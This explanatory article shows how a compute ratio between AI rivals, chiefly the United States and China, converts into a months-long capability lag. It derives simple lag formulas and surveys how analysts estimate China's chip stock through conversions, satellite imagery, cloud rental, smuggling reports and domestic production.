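# How a compute gap between AI rivals converts into a time gap

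## Compute, algorithmic progress and what it means to be behind

A compute gap is the difference in computing power that two developers, or two countries, can put into building artificial intelligence. A time gap is the delay between the leader reaching some level of ability and the follower reaching it. A compute gap becomes a time gap because reaching a given level of ability takes less computing power as researchers find better methods and better data. A developer with too few chips to match the leader today can therefore reach the leader's present level later, even with the chips it already has. How much later depends on the size of the compute gap and on how fast the required computing power falls. The main real case in late 2026 is the United States and China, where the United States has about ten times as much compute as China.

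### One training run and a whole stock of chips

Developers train an AI model with software that repeatedly adjusts billions of numbers inside the model until its outputs fit a huge body of examples. The computing power this takes is called "compute". The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists compute as one of three inputs to progress, alongside algorithms and data. More compute allows a larger model and more training data, and performance then tends to rise by a predictable amount for each tenfold increase in compute. These regularities, called scaling laws, are based on observation and could break down at sizes nobody has tried.

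The compute used in a training run is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is a single piece of arithmetic such as an addition or a multiplication. Bengio and colleagues report that the largest runs have probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP and that the compute used to train the most demanding models has grown about fivefold a year.

A stock of chips is a capacity to do a certain number of operations per second. The total FLOP it produces depends on how many chips a developer uses and for how long. For example, 100,000 chips that each sustain 400 trillion operations per second for 90 days would do roughly 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, enough for a training run of the largest class. Over a full year, the same chips could do four such runs, or one run and a lot of other work. Since some chips are much faster than others, analysts usually state a stock in chip-equivalents, the number of chips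 of one reference model that would do the same work.

In practice, most of the capacity goes to work other than final training runs. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI development, estimated that OpenAI spent around $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024. Only about $500 million of that paid for final training runs, meaning the runs that produced the released models, excluding the experimental runs that prepared for them. The rest went to experiments, generating artificial training data, basic research and similar work. This is an outside estimate for one company in one year, but Bengio and colleagues also report that most of AI companies' compute spending goes to research and development.

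On those figures, a rival with a tenth of OpenAI's research compute could have done the same final runs, but it would have had no compute left for the experiments that showed OpenAI which runs were worth doing. It would have had to learn that some other way, for instance by watching what worked for OpenAI. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) similarly argues that US controls on exporting advanced chips to China have more trouble affecting individual training runs than the country's compute ecosystem as a whole.

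Run size and chip stock can also change at different rates. OpenAI probably trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, and Epoch AI noted in 2025 that companies kept building data centres while the growth of training runs slowed. OpenAI has since committed about $50 billion to compute for 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI. The compute ratio, R, is the leader's compute divided by the follower's, on the same date and by the same measure, because a ratio of chip stocks may differ from a ratio of largest training runs.

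### Why states count chips

Governments that worry about a rival's AI have good reason to start with hardware, because it is concentrated in a few places. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, a study of how states could lose the ability to restrain AI development, reports that a relatively small number of large data centres hold the vast majority of the world's AI chips, weighted by performance. A handful of factories make virtually all the high-end chips, and those factories depend on a few suppliers of specialised memory and of the lithography machines that print the circuits. Barnett is writing about an international agreement, but the same bottlenecks help an intelligence analyst who only wants to count the chips.

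The chip count is incomplete, because smuggled chips may leave no formal records and states may be unwilling to open military data centres to anyone. Even so, chips are physical objects that someone has to manufacture, ship, house and power.

A training method is an idea and some code, so outsiders have far less evidence of it. Barnett suggests that states might verify limits on AI research by keeping track of researchers and interviewing them regularly, but a state that bars inspectors from its military data centres may also bar them from a classified research programme. However, few people can push the frontier forward, so a government would struggle to recruit many of them in secret.

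An observer can thus see chips fairly well but algorithmic progress only poorly. Algorithmic progress changes what those chips can do, so a stock too small to train some dangerous model this year may be large enough in two years without any new chips. In Barnett's limiting case, one consumer graphics card would be enough, and counting chips would probably be useless for controlling such models.

### How better methods stand in for chips

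Algorithmic progress is the yearly fall in the training compute needed to reach a fixed capability. Anson Ho of Epoch AI (2026), in *The least understood driver of AI progress*, calls it software progress and explains it with a graph. The horizontal axis shows training compute, with each step ten times the last, and the vertical axis shows capability. Models trained with the same methods fall along a rising line.

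When somebody finds a better method, the whole line shifts to the left, and every level of capability takes less compute than before. Because the horizontal axis is logarithmic, shifting the line by a given distance divides the compute required by a given factor, which Ho calls the compute efficiency gain. With a gain of three, a model that used to take 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP takes 10²⁵.

The same shift also lets a developer reach a higher capability with the same amount of compute as before. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) measures progress both as a fall in the compute needed for a fixed capability and as a rise in the capability reached with fixed compute. GPT-5 illustrates the first, since it outperforms GPT-4.5 on a range of tests although it probably took less compute to train. OpenAI's small open model gpt-oss-20b illustrates the second, since it took about as much training compute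 as GPT-3 and does substantially better on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. The fall in compute matters most for a follower, which has to use the chips it has to match a capability level set by someone else.

Researchers combine the two inputs into one number, effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency relative to a base year. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year and the base year is 2024, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 2026 has an effective compute of 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP, because getting the same result with 2024 methods would take nine times as many operations. If this account is right, two developers with equal effective compute should end up with about equally capable models, whatever their mix of physical compute and algorithmic efficiency.

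This picture is a simplification, as Ho says. It assumes that the old and new lines are parallel, so that a better method saves the same factor at every scale. Experiments in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) suggest that the saving grows with scale for at least one famous improvement, the move from an older network design called the LSTM to the Transformer, which underlies today's language models. A modern Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. Those are tiny runs by current standards, and nobody knows how far the pattern extends, but a single efficiency figure may overstate how much a developer with small runs gains from better methods.

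The word "algorithmic" may also be misleading, because Ho thinks most of the efficiency gain may come from better data, an argument he credits to the researcher Beren Millidge. Ho compares GPT-2 with DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released almost six years later. If efficiency had grown tenfold a year, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times as efficient, but the two designs do not look different enough to explain a gain close to that size. Developers used to train on raw text from the web. They now filter it heavily, mix it with care and add artificial text aimed at the tasks they want the model to do well. They also pay a lot for this work. Surge AI, a company that supplies training data, had revenue of more than $1 billion.

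Ho is not sure that data can explain so much of the progress. Some studies try to leave out models trained on artificial data or on other models' outputs, and still find very rapid progress. But if data does matter this much, part of what looks like research skill is data that a developer can buy or generate with a stronger model. DistilBERT, a small early language model, learned from a larger one, BERT, and kept 97% of its capability with about 3% of the training compute. Training this way reduces the compute needed to reach a level that a bigger model has already reached, but does not by itself take a developer past that level.

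Below, "algorithmic progress" covers all of these sources of efficiency, including data, because a follower short of chips benefits from any of them. It does not include savings in the cost of running a finished model.

### Three ways to be behind

Saying that China is behind the United States in AI can mean several things. Here, a lag is the time between the leader first reaching a given capability and the follower reaching the same one. For example, *Time* magazine cites Epoch AI's finding that Chinese language models have trailed American ones by seven months on average. A follower with a seven-month lag is where the leader was seven months ago, but it may never catch up, because the leader keeps advancing.

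Converting a gap in benchmark scores into a time lag requires knowing how fast scores are rising. Epoch AI combines results from many tests into a single Capabilities Index, on which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164 in September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*. If the best score were rising by twelve points a year, that two-point gap would equal two months of progress; at four points a year, it would equal six. A developer can also be behind in one skill while leading in another. On software engineering, the order reverses, with Fable 5.1 at 167 and Astra at 164.

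The third meaning of being behind concerns chips. Dan Wang's *America and China*, published in the Hoover Institution's magazine Freedom Frequency in November 2026, says that American labs lead by six to nine months and that the United States has roughly seven times China's compute capacity. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) puts the ratio at about nine to one and contrasts a "multiyear lead on compute" with a lead of a few months in research and development.

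America can be years ahead of China in compute but only months ahead in the quality of its models. A multiyear lead on compute presumably means that China would need years to build up as large a stock of chips as America has now. Chinese developers can train a model as good as today's best American one sooner than that, because algorithmic progress reduces the number of chips needed to do it. How much sooner depends on the rate of that progress.

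### Ways of quoting the rate

Sources report the rate of algorithmic progress in different units. Some give a factor per year, written here as g. If g = 3, a developer needs a third as much compute to reach the same capability a year later. Others give a halving time, the number of months in which the compute requirement falls by half. Still others use orders of magnitude (factors of ten) per year.

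If the rate is steady, the requirement falls to 1/gᵗ of its starting value after t years. It reaches one half when t = ln 2 / ln g, where ln is the natural logarithm, so the halving time in months is 12 × ln 2 / ln g. Conversely, a halving time of H months means that g = 2^(12/H), so a halving time of six months means that g = 4.

| Factor per year (g) | Compute still needed after a year | Orders of magnitude per year | Halving time |
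|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | 33% | 0.48 | 7.6 months |
| 10× | 10% | 1.00 | 3.6 months |
| 20× | 5% | 1.30 | 2.8 months |

These three rates all fall within the range of serious estimates, and Ho's best guess is about 10× a year, with a wide margin on either side. The differences between the rates look different when expressed as halving times. Going from 10× to 20× doubles the annual multiple but shortens the halving time by less than a month, while going from 3× to 10× shortens it by about four months.

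In the simplest version of the problem, a rival has a tenth of the leader's compute, and the compute needed for any given capability falls by the same factor each year. How many months behind is the rival?

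## The formula that turns a compute ratio into a lag

If the compute needed for a given capability falls to a third each year, a rival that has a tenth of the leader's compute and gets no new chips is about 25 months behind. If the rival's compute also grows fivefold a year, about as fast as the largest training runs have grown, the lag is ten months.

### A follower with no new chips

Suppose the leader has just finished a model, and the follower can put F operations into a training run. The leader used R times as many, or R × F. Suppose also that the follower knows all of the leader's methods, so that today it would need exactly R × F operations to train an equally good model. Each year better methods divide that requirement by g, so after t years it is R × F / gᵗ. The follower can train the model once the requirement has fallen to F, which happens when gᵗ = R. Taking logarithms of both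 sides gives t × ln g = ln R, and therefore, in years,

fixed-hardware lag = ln R / ln g

The follower's compute, F, drops out, so the lag depends on the compute ratio and the rate of algorithmic progress, not on how much compute either side has.

With R = 10 and g = 3, the lag is 2.303 / 1.099 = 2.10 years, or 25 months. The largest training run that Epoch AI lists, for xAI's model Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A follower limited to 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP could not have trained an equally good model on the day Grok 4 was finished. A year later, matching Grok 4 would take 1.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP. After two years it would take 5.6 × 10²⁵, and about a month after that the requirement would fall to the follower's 5 × 10²⁵.

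g = 3 is only an illustrative value, and a fairly low one. Bengio and colleagues report that studies of language models suggest about 3× a year but cannot rule out rates from 2× to 6×. Anson Ho of Epoch AI considers 10× a year most likely, which would make the lag exactly one year.

It is often easier to count halvings. To close a twofold gap the compute requirement has to halve once, to close a fourfold gap twice, and to close an eightfold gap three times. In general it has to halve log₂ R times, so

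fixed-hardware lag = halving time × log₂ R

At g = 3 the halving time is 7.6 months. A tenfold gap takes log₂ 10 = 3.32 halvings, which gives 25 months again. A hundredfold gap takes 6.64 halvings, or 50 months, which is twice as long because each factor of ten takes the same time to close.

### A follower whose compute also grows

Most followers keep buying chips. If the follower's compute grows by a factor h each year, it has F × hᵗ after t years, while the requirement has fallen to R × F / gᵗ. The two are equal when gᵗ × hᵗ = R, so

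growing-hardware lag = ln R / (ln g + ln h)

With h = 5, new chips multiply the follower's effective compute by five each year and better methods triple it, so together they raise it fifteenfold. A tenfold increase therefore takes 2.303 / (1.099 + 1.609) = 0.85 years, or about 10 months.

If methods did not improve, the follower would have to close the whole gap with chips. This hardware-only lag would be ln R / ln h years, or 17 months at h = 5.

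| Lag | Formula | R = 10, g = 3, h = 5 | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-hardware | ln R / ln g | 25 months | Time until a follower with no new chips can match the leader's present model |
| Hardware-only | ln R / ln h | 17 months | Time until the follower has as much compute as the leader has now |
| Growing-hardware | ln R / (ln g + ln h) | 10 months | Time until a follower with better methods and more chips can match the leader's present model |

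An official who wants to know what a perfect chip embargo would achieve needs the fixed-hardware lag, while one forecasting the race as it is actually going needs the growing-hardware lag. The hardware-only lag measures how far behind a rival is in chips, but it is easy to misread as how far behind the rival is in AI.

Epoch AI's estimates show how much the misreading matters. Using data up to January 2025, Epoch found that the compute in China's largest language-model training runs had grown 2.9× a year since late 2021, against 4.8× elsewhere. At 2.9× a year, Chinese runs would take about two years to reach the size the largest runs elsewhere had already reached, which implies a gap of a little over eightfold. (Fitting the Chinese trend differently gave 3.5× a year and a wait of a year and a half.) If methods also improved threefold a year, Chinese developers would match the capability of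 those runs in about 12 months, half the time they would need to match the compute.

### How fast the follower's compute grows

The value h = 5 comes from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), which estimates that the compute used in the world's largest training runs has grown 5× a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of 4× to 6×. Epoch AI finds similar growth across AI models of all kinds, at 4.4× a year since 2010, mostly because developers spent more and partly because chips improved.

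This is the growth rate of the leaders' runs, but h in the formula is the growth rate of the follower's compute. Using the Chinese figure of 2.9× would make the lag nearly 13 months. A follower on a flat budget would have a much lower h, but its compute would still grow if it could buy the newest chips. Epoch AI estimates that chip performance per dollar has risen 49% a year since 2023.

| Growth of the follower's compute (h) | Where a value like this comes from | Lag at R = 10, g = 3 |
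|---|---|---|
| 1× | No new chips | 25 months |
| 1.5× | A flat budget spent on ever better chips | 18 months |
| 2.5× | Growth in the computing power of AI chips sold worldwide each quarter | 14 months |
| 2.9× | Largest Chinese training runs, late 2021 to January 2025 | 13 months |
| 4× | OpenAI's total computing power in 2024 and in 2025 | 11 months |
| 5× | Largest training runs worldwide since 2020 | 10 months |

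The lag changes a lot when h goes from 1 to 2.5 but only a little from 2.5 to 5. An analyst therefore needs to know whether the follower is getting a steady supply of new chips, but the exact rate matters less.

There is good reason to expect h to fall. Developers have made training runs bigger partly by making them longer, and Epoch AI estimates that the length of frontier runs has grown about 1.4× a year. Runs of more than about nine months are probably a waste of money, and on current trends developers will reach that limit around 2027. If runs stopped getting longer, growth would fall from 5× a year to about 3.6×, unless developers added chips faster to compensate. At 3.6×, the lag would be a little under 12 months.

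Money and construction are the other limits. The largest runs already cost about $500 million in compute, and Bengio and colleagues expect the next generation to cost between $1 billion and $10 billion, so growth would slow substantially if those investments did not pay off. Epoch AI estimates that each tenfold increase in a developer's compute adds about a year to the time between planning a project and using it, because the developer has to build data centres, power plants and eventually chip factories. A developer can avoid this delay for a while by giving training a larger share of its chips. Using spending figures up to mid-2025, Epoch AI thought that this could sustain growth of 5× a year for only another one or two years.

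The leading companies have also been increasing their share of the world's chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's compute roughly quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025, which is faster than chip sales grew. It points out that this cannot go on for long, because once the top developers use most of the world's chips, their compute can grow only as fast as total production.

R and h have to describe the same kind of compute, whether that is the largest training run or the national chip stock. The choice can change the estimated lag a lot. In AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins*, a group of forecasters expected China to be only three to six months behind, although the United States had five times its compute. With R = 5, g = 3 and h = 5, the formula gives seven months. The forecasters reasoned that progress depends on how much compute a single project has. No US company had more than about 15%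 of the world's advanced compute, so a Chinese government that pooled its country's chips in one project could face a ratio much smaller than five.

### Methods that arrive late

So far the follower has learned the leader's methods at once. Suppose instead that they reach it after a delay of d years, so that at time t the follower works with the methods the leader had at time t − d. The compute it needs is then R × F / gᵗ⁻ᵈ. Setting this equal to F × hᵗ and solving for t gives

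lag with delay = (ln R + d × ln g) / (ln g + ln h)

A half-year delay raises the lag from 10.2 months to 12.6. At g = 3, missing half a year of progress makes the follower's methods 1.7 times less efficient, which has the same effect as having up-to-date methods but facing a compute ratio of 17. The follower makes up the extra factor in 2.4 months because its effective compute grows fifteenfold a year. A follower with no new chips can make it up only through better methods, so the delay adds the full six months and brings the lag to 31 months.

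Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) offers some evidence on how long the delay d might be. Even a developer that understood a rival's methods on the day of release would need a new training run, which might take three months. A three-month delay makes the lag 11.4 months. Working out the methods also takes time. A small team of academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release, although DeepMind published only limited information. A seven-month delay makes the lag 13 months. Several companies also followed o1, OpenAI's first model trained to reason at length before answering, within months. In these examples, the delay adds between one and three months to the lag, which is less than the difference between a follower that gets new chips and one that does not.

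### Matching a level and drawing level

The follower will reach the leader's present level in ten months, but the leader will have advanced by then. If both sides' compute grows fivefold a year and both use the same methods, their effective compute will grow tenfold in those ten months, and the leader will still have ten times as much as the follower. As Epoch AI notes, an improvement that helps both sides equally leaves a tenfold gap unchanged. The follower stays ten months behind for as long as the growth rates hold.

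In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) plot performance against spending on training compute, so both cheaper chips and better methods shift the curve. The shift lets more developers afford a given level of performance, which they call the access effect. It also raises the performance a given budget can buy, which they call the performance effect, and this helps the biggest spenders as much as anyone.

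GPT-3 illustrates the access effect. It cost OpenAI at least $4.6 million to train in 2020. Two years later, when OpenAI was working on GPT-4, the company Mosaic said it could get GPT-3's performance for a tenth of the price. A developer with a tenth of OpenAI's budget was therefore about two years behind, close to the 25 months in the first calculation. The comparison is loose because the lower price reflects cheaper chips as well as better methods.

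The lag formula measures the access effect, and the performance effect explains why the access effect alone does not let a follower catch up. Pilz and colleagues describe a large investor, a company with a moderate budget and an individual who all want some capability X. The large investor gets X first, then the company, then the individual, and by then the large investor can do far more. If X is dangerous, only the large investor has to be trusted with it during the lag before the company gets it.

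Tasks with a performance ceiling are an exception. Programs have read handwritten digits with more than 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so extra compute no longer gives much of an advantage. On such tasks, the leader stops gaining from the performance effect and followers catch up, even if they never have as much compute.

Pilz and colleagues first assume that each actor's spending stays constant, and then drop the assumption because the largest investors have raised their spending faster than others. GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million, more than twenty times as much as GPT-3. To see what this does to the lag, let the leader's compute grow by a factor k a year while the follower's grows by h. The compute ratio is then multiplied by k / h every year. The follower's lag in reaching the level that the leader will have s years from now is

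lag = (ln R + s × (ln k − ln h)) / (ln g + ln h)

Epoch AI measured growth rates of k = 4.8 and h = 2.9 up to January 2025. If R = 10 and g = 3, those rates give a lag that starts at 12.8 months and grows by 2.8 months every year. The lag grows even though the follower's models improve quickly, because the leader's improve faster.

If the follower's compute grows faster than the leader's, the lag shrinks and reaches zero after ln R / (ln h − ln k) years. The algorithmic rate does not appear in this expression because both rivals use the same methods. Shared methods help the follower reach the leader's old levels sooner, but they cannot bring it level with the leader. A follower that starts with a tenth of the leader's compute and grows it 5× a year would draw level in 3.3 years if the leader's compute grew 2.5× a year, and in more than ten years if it grew 4× a year.

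A leader might also stop on purpose, for example to work on safety. How long the follower then took to draw level would depend on how much of its progress came from the leader. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) argues that the better question is what the gap would look like if the United States slowed down. It divides China's AI capabilities into those China produces itself and those it derives from the United States, for instance through smuggled chips or by training on the outputs of American models. If the follower's methods kept improving threefold a year without the leader's help, it would draw level in ten months, the length of its present lag. If all its new methods came from the leader, they would stop improving once it had copied the last of them, and even with up-to-date methods it would need the full 17 months of the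 hardware-only lag. An observer can't tell from the present lag which of these is closer to the truth.

### What a change in the ratio does to the lag

Chip policies usually change the compute ratio only somewhat, and the formula converts that change into time. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, describes a United States that must choose between making deals with China and enforcing its chip controls. Suppose a deal let China buy enough chips to cut the ratio from 10 to 5. The fixed-hardware lag would fall by ln 2 / ln 3 years, or 7.6 months, from 25.2 months to 17.6. The growing-hardware lag would fall by ln 2 / (ln 3 + ln 5) years, or 3.1 months, from 10.2 months to 7.1.

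The sale matters less when hardware is growing because the follower would soon have had the extra compute anyway. At h = 5, its compute doubles about every five months. The saving doesn't depend on the starting ratio, so going from 4 to 2 also saves 7.6 months on fixed hardware and 3.1 on growing hardware. These figures are for a single sale. Sales that continued year after year could also raise h, which would shrink the lag further.

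Diverting some of the leader's compute to other work delays it only slightly. If the leader moves a tenth of its compute from building more capable models to safety research, it has to wait until growth replaces what it gave up. With g = 3 and h = 5 on both sides, this takes ln(1 / 0.9) / (ln 3 + ln 5) = 0.039 years, or about 14 days. The delay stays at about 14 days even if the leader keeps a tenth of its compute on safety work for years.

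This holds only if the diversion does not slow the leader's research into better methods, which also takes a lot of compute. If the diversion cut the leader's algorithmic rate from 3 to 2.9, the leader would lose another four or five days every year.

How much of its lead the leader loses depends heavily on where the chips go. If a twelfth of the leader's stock went to the follower, the leader's compute would fall from 10 units to 9.17 and the follower's would rise from 1 to 1.83, which would cut the ratio from 10 to 5. The leader would lose 3.1 months of its lead, compared with 12 days if it used the same chips for safety research. Nearly all of the 3.1-month loss comes from the follower's gain, because the chips are a small share of the leader's stock but almost double the follower's.

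Parrack considers a much larger diversion, in which the United States would keep its spending on AI research and development at twice China's and put the rest of its advantage into safety and security. By the formula, cutting the ratio from nine to two would shorten the growing-hardware lag from 9.7 months to 3.1. Parrack nevertheless expects the American lead to grow, because AI systems now do some of the research, so more compute makes research faster. Parrack roughly estimates that 3.5 times as much compute makes research 1.9 times as fast. The formula leaves out this effect because it uses the same g for both sides. The lead would grow only if the United States also kept the resulting methods to itself, which is why Parrack wants part of the diverted compute to go into security.

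### What the formula assumes

The algebra is simple because it uses a single number, g, for algorithmic progress at all times, on both sides and in runs of every size.

In the formula, the compute requirement falls by the same proportion every month. Actual progress comes partly in jumps, as it did with the first reasoning models, so a follower may gain very little for half a year and then a lot within weeks. The calculated lag is an average over such periods.

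In the formula, both sides also share their algorithms, either immediately or after a fixed delay. A follower that learns only some of the leader's methods has a lower g than the leader, so its lag is longer. A follower that can train on the outputs of the leader's models may reach the leader's earlier levels sooner than the formula predicts.

The saving also has to be the same for small and large runs. If it grows with scale, as it did in the move from LSTMs to Transformers, the follower's lag is longer than calculated.

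Finally, the formula applies only if the follower trains its own models. Pilz and colleagues also assume this at first, then list other ways a follower can get models, such as using ones that developers publish or ones that spies steal. A follower that obtains the leader's finished model needs no training compute, and its lag is the time it takes to copy the file.

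## How large the compute gap is and what should be counted

Estimates of the ratio of US to Chinese compute range from about 3 to 1 to about 14 to 1, mostly because analysts count different things. *How to Increase America's AI Lead Over China* (Pilz and Khan, 2026), a study for the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, reportedly gives several ratios. America's top five developers have 10 times as much compute as China's top five, with an 80% interval of 6 to 18. Counting chips by the country they are in gives 11 to 1, and counting them by the country of whoever uses them gives 8.1 to 1. Measured by memory bandwidth, or how fast chips can fetch data, the ratio is 6.2 to 1.

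The right ratio depends on the question. To estimate when a Chinese developer could match an American model, an analyst should count all the compute that developer can use, including chips it rents abroad. Only chips located in China should count when estimating what the country would have left if the United States cut off those rentals.

### Converting chips into a common unit

Analysts usually state chip stocks in equivalents of Nvidia's H100. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, count Huawei's Ascend 910C as 0.76 of an H100 and Nvidia's newer B200 as 2.5 H100s. By that conversion, 100,000 B200s equal about 330,000 Ascend 910Cs. RAND gives a similar figure of 300,000.

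Counting chips without adjusting for their performance makes the gap look much smaller. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), projected that the United States would have 14.3 million AI chips at the end of 2025 and China 4.6 million, a ratio of about three to one. CSIS noted that the gap in compute was larger because American chips were better. Its Chinese total included 1.9 million H20s and B20s, which Nvidia designed for the Chinese market under US export rules. The H20 has only about 15% of an H100's processing speed.

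The conversion usually relies on the manufacturer's stated top speed, which itself depends on a convention. CSIS credits an H100 with 4 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, while Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026), an entry in a directory of data centres, uses about half that figure. The higher figure assumes that the chip can skip half of the multiplications because they involve zeros. R stays the same if an analyst uses the same convention for both countries, but using the higher figure for American chips and the lower one for Chinese chips would double R, which at g = 3 adds 7.6 months to the fixed-hardware lag.

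CSIS also compares 8,840 exaflops at five American labs (an exaflop is 10¹⁸ operations per second) with a Chinese target of 300 exaflops for a national computing network, a ratio of about thirty to one. This ratio is a poor guide to R because the network is only part of China's compute and the two totals may follow different conventions.

Developers may also get less out of a chip than its stated speed suggests. By stated speed, Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as the largest source of AI computing power in China, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Yet *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, by Blablová and Rahman, reports that China's top developers, including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek, still rely primarily on Nvidia chips. Part of the reason is probably Nvidia's software and networking, which RAND considers unmatched by Chinese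 alternatives. If Huawei's chips made up half of China's compute and delivered only half their stated speed, China's usable compute would be a quarter lower, a compute ratio of 10 would become 13, and the fixed-hardware lag would be three months longer.

A chip's performance also depends on its memory bandwidth, which is how fast it can read data from memory. A language model writes text one small piece at a time, and for each piece the chip has to read the model's billions of numbers from memory, so a fast processor may spend much of its time waiting. Memory bandwidth therefore matters most when a model is producing text. Models do this when they answer customers and in a growing part of training, where they attempt problems repeatedly and learn from the attempts that succeed. Processing speed matters more in the earlier stage of training, when a model learns from existing text and the chip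 can handle many pieces at once.

The H20 processes more slowly than an H100 but has slightly more bandwidth. China's large stock of such chips may explain why Pilz and Khan's ratio is lower for bandwidth than for processing speed. For a Chinese developer whose next model depends mainly on practising problems, the bandwidth ratio of 6.2 may be a better measure of the gap than the processing-speed ratio of 10.

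An earlier IFP analysis found that the value of a newer chip varies with the job. Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the B200, was close to equal with the older H200 for many uses of finished models, but up to five times better for the uses that suited it best. It was 1.5 times better for training, so IFP concluded that Chinese labs could match American training supercomputers with the older chips at 50% extra cost. An H200 processes no faster than an H100, so converting by stated speed would have put Blackwell's advantage at 2.5 times.

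### Counting the chips in one data centre

Cottier and Bye estimated how much compute Huawei has at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, mostly from satellite images. The site is one of China's largest AI data centres. Chips turn the electricity they use into heat, so the number, type and size of the cooling units on a building indicate how much power its equipment can draw. They left out one zone of the campus because its buildings had too few cooling towers for AI chips. They estimated that the four remaining buildings could support 286 megawatts of computing equipment.

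They then looked for signs that the buildings were running. In some images the cooling tower fans had coloured "ghosts", which meant the fans were turning, and another image showed water vapour above a tower. Three buildings were running by August 2026. Epoch AI assumes that about 76% of the racks are occupied, which puts the equipment in those three buildings at 170 megawatts.

Satellite images don't show which chips are inside a building, so Cottier and Bye assumed that Huawei filled each one with the chip models it had been selling four months earlier. Their estimate was about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs, or 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval of 36,000 to 141,000.

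The top of that interval is almost four times the bottom. If the estimate of China's whole stock were as uncertain, the fixed-hardware lag at g = 3 would be uncertain by 15 months. Some errors would cancel out across many sites, but a wrong assumption about how much power Huawei's servers need would push every estimate in the same direction.

Analysts who compare power instead of chips will also underestimate the gap. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, using 1.9 gigawatts. That is about 1.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, compared with 2.1 at Horinger. OpenAI therefore had about 11 times as much power as Horinger has now but 21 times as much compute.

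### Chips that China owns, rents or smuggles

National estimates usually start from chip sales, because nobody could inspect every data centre. Epoch AI (2026) uses company disclosures, analysts' estimates and capital spending to work out who bought Nvidia's chips, and assigns all of Huawei's chips to China. It estimates that at the end of 2025 Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the compute in the leading AI chips sold in recent years. Five American companies owned more than 70%, and Google alone owned about 25%.

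Fewer chips are running than have been sold, because installation takes time. By the end of 2025 manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents worldwide, but only about 16 million would have been running if installation took three months, and about 12 million if it took six. The delay affects R only if it differs between the two countries. When a stock triples every year, as the world's did in 2025, each extra month of delay in one country reduces its running chips by about 9%.

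A bigger problem is that ownership figures miss the chips Chinese companies rent. Export controls stop them from buying advanced American chips, but they can use the same chips through cloud services. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, estimates that renting even a modest share of American cloud capacity could be adding more than 60% to China's compute. Rented compute is hard to measure because photographs of a data centre don't show who its customers are.

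Pilz and Khan's figures suggest a smaller amount. If Chinese rental of chips in the United States fully explained why the ratio of US to Chinese compute is 11 to 1 by location but 8.1 to 1 by user, Chinese users would be renting about 3% of the compute in the United States. That is about a third as much compute as there is in China.

Smugglers try to hide their sales, so estimates of smuggling rely on court cases and investigative reporting. Epoch AI added up allegations of diverted or missing chips and got almost 300,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, a quarter of what China had legally imported or produced. It describes this total as neither an upper nor a lower bound. Courts have not yet ruled on most of the allegations, and some smuggling has presumably gone undetected. Doubling the estimate would shorten the fixed-hardware lag by about two months at g = 3, so smuggling is probably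 a smaller source of error than rental.

By a rough calculation, counting smuggled and rented chips could cut the ratio by more than half. Epoch AI's figures imply that China had about 1.2 million H100-equivalents of legal and domestic chips at the end of 2025, while the five American companies had about 14 million, a ratio of 12. Adding the smuggled chips raises China's total to 1.5 million and lowers the ratio to 9. If China also rented chips equal to 60% of that total from the American companies, it would have the use of 2.4 million and they would have 13.1 million, a ratio of about 5.5. At g = 3, the fixed-hardware lag is 27 months for a ratio of 12, 24 months for 9 and 19 months for 5.5.

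ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* tried to include all of these sources by adding up chip shipments, domestic production, smuggling reports and cloud access. The next day, ChinaTalk published a second estimate based on how much compute China's AI companies would need for the work they do. Both came to roughly 2.8 million H100-equivalents. The analysts compared results only after finishing, so the agreement is some evidence that the number is about right, but both methods involved a lot of guesswork. ChinaTalk was confident only that the total was correct to within a factor of ten, which is as large as the compute gap itself.

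### How much China makes for itself

China's domestic production is also hard to count. Huawei had sold about 907,000 Ascend 910Cs and 600,000 910Bs by the end of March 2026, according to Cottier and Bye, but factories in China did not make all of the silicon. RAND reports that the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC made about 3 million dies (the pieces of silicon that do the computing) for Huawei after a Chinese proxy company placed the orders. Those dies were equivalent to about a million H100s. A 910C contains two dies and a 910B contains one, so the chips Huawei had sold needed about 2.4 million dies, and TSMC could in principle have made all of them. An analyst who treats Huawei's sales as a measure of Chinese manufacturing could therefore overestimate how fast China's compute will grow once the imported dies run out.

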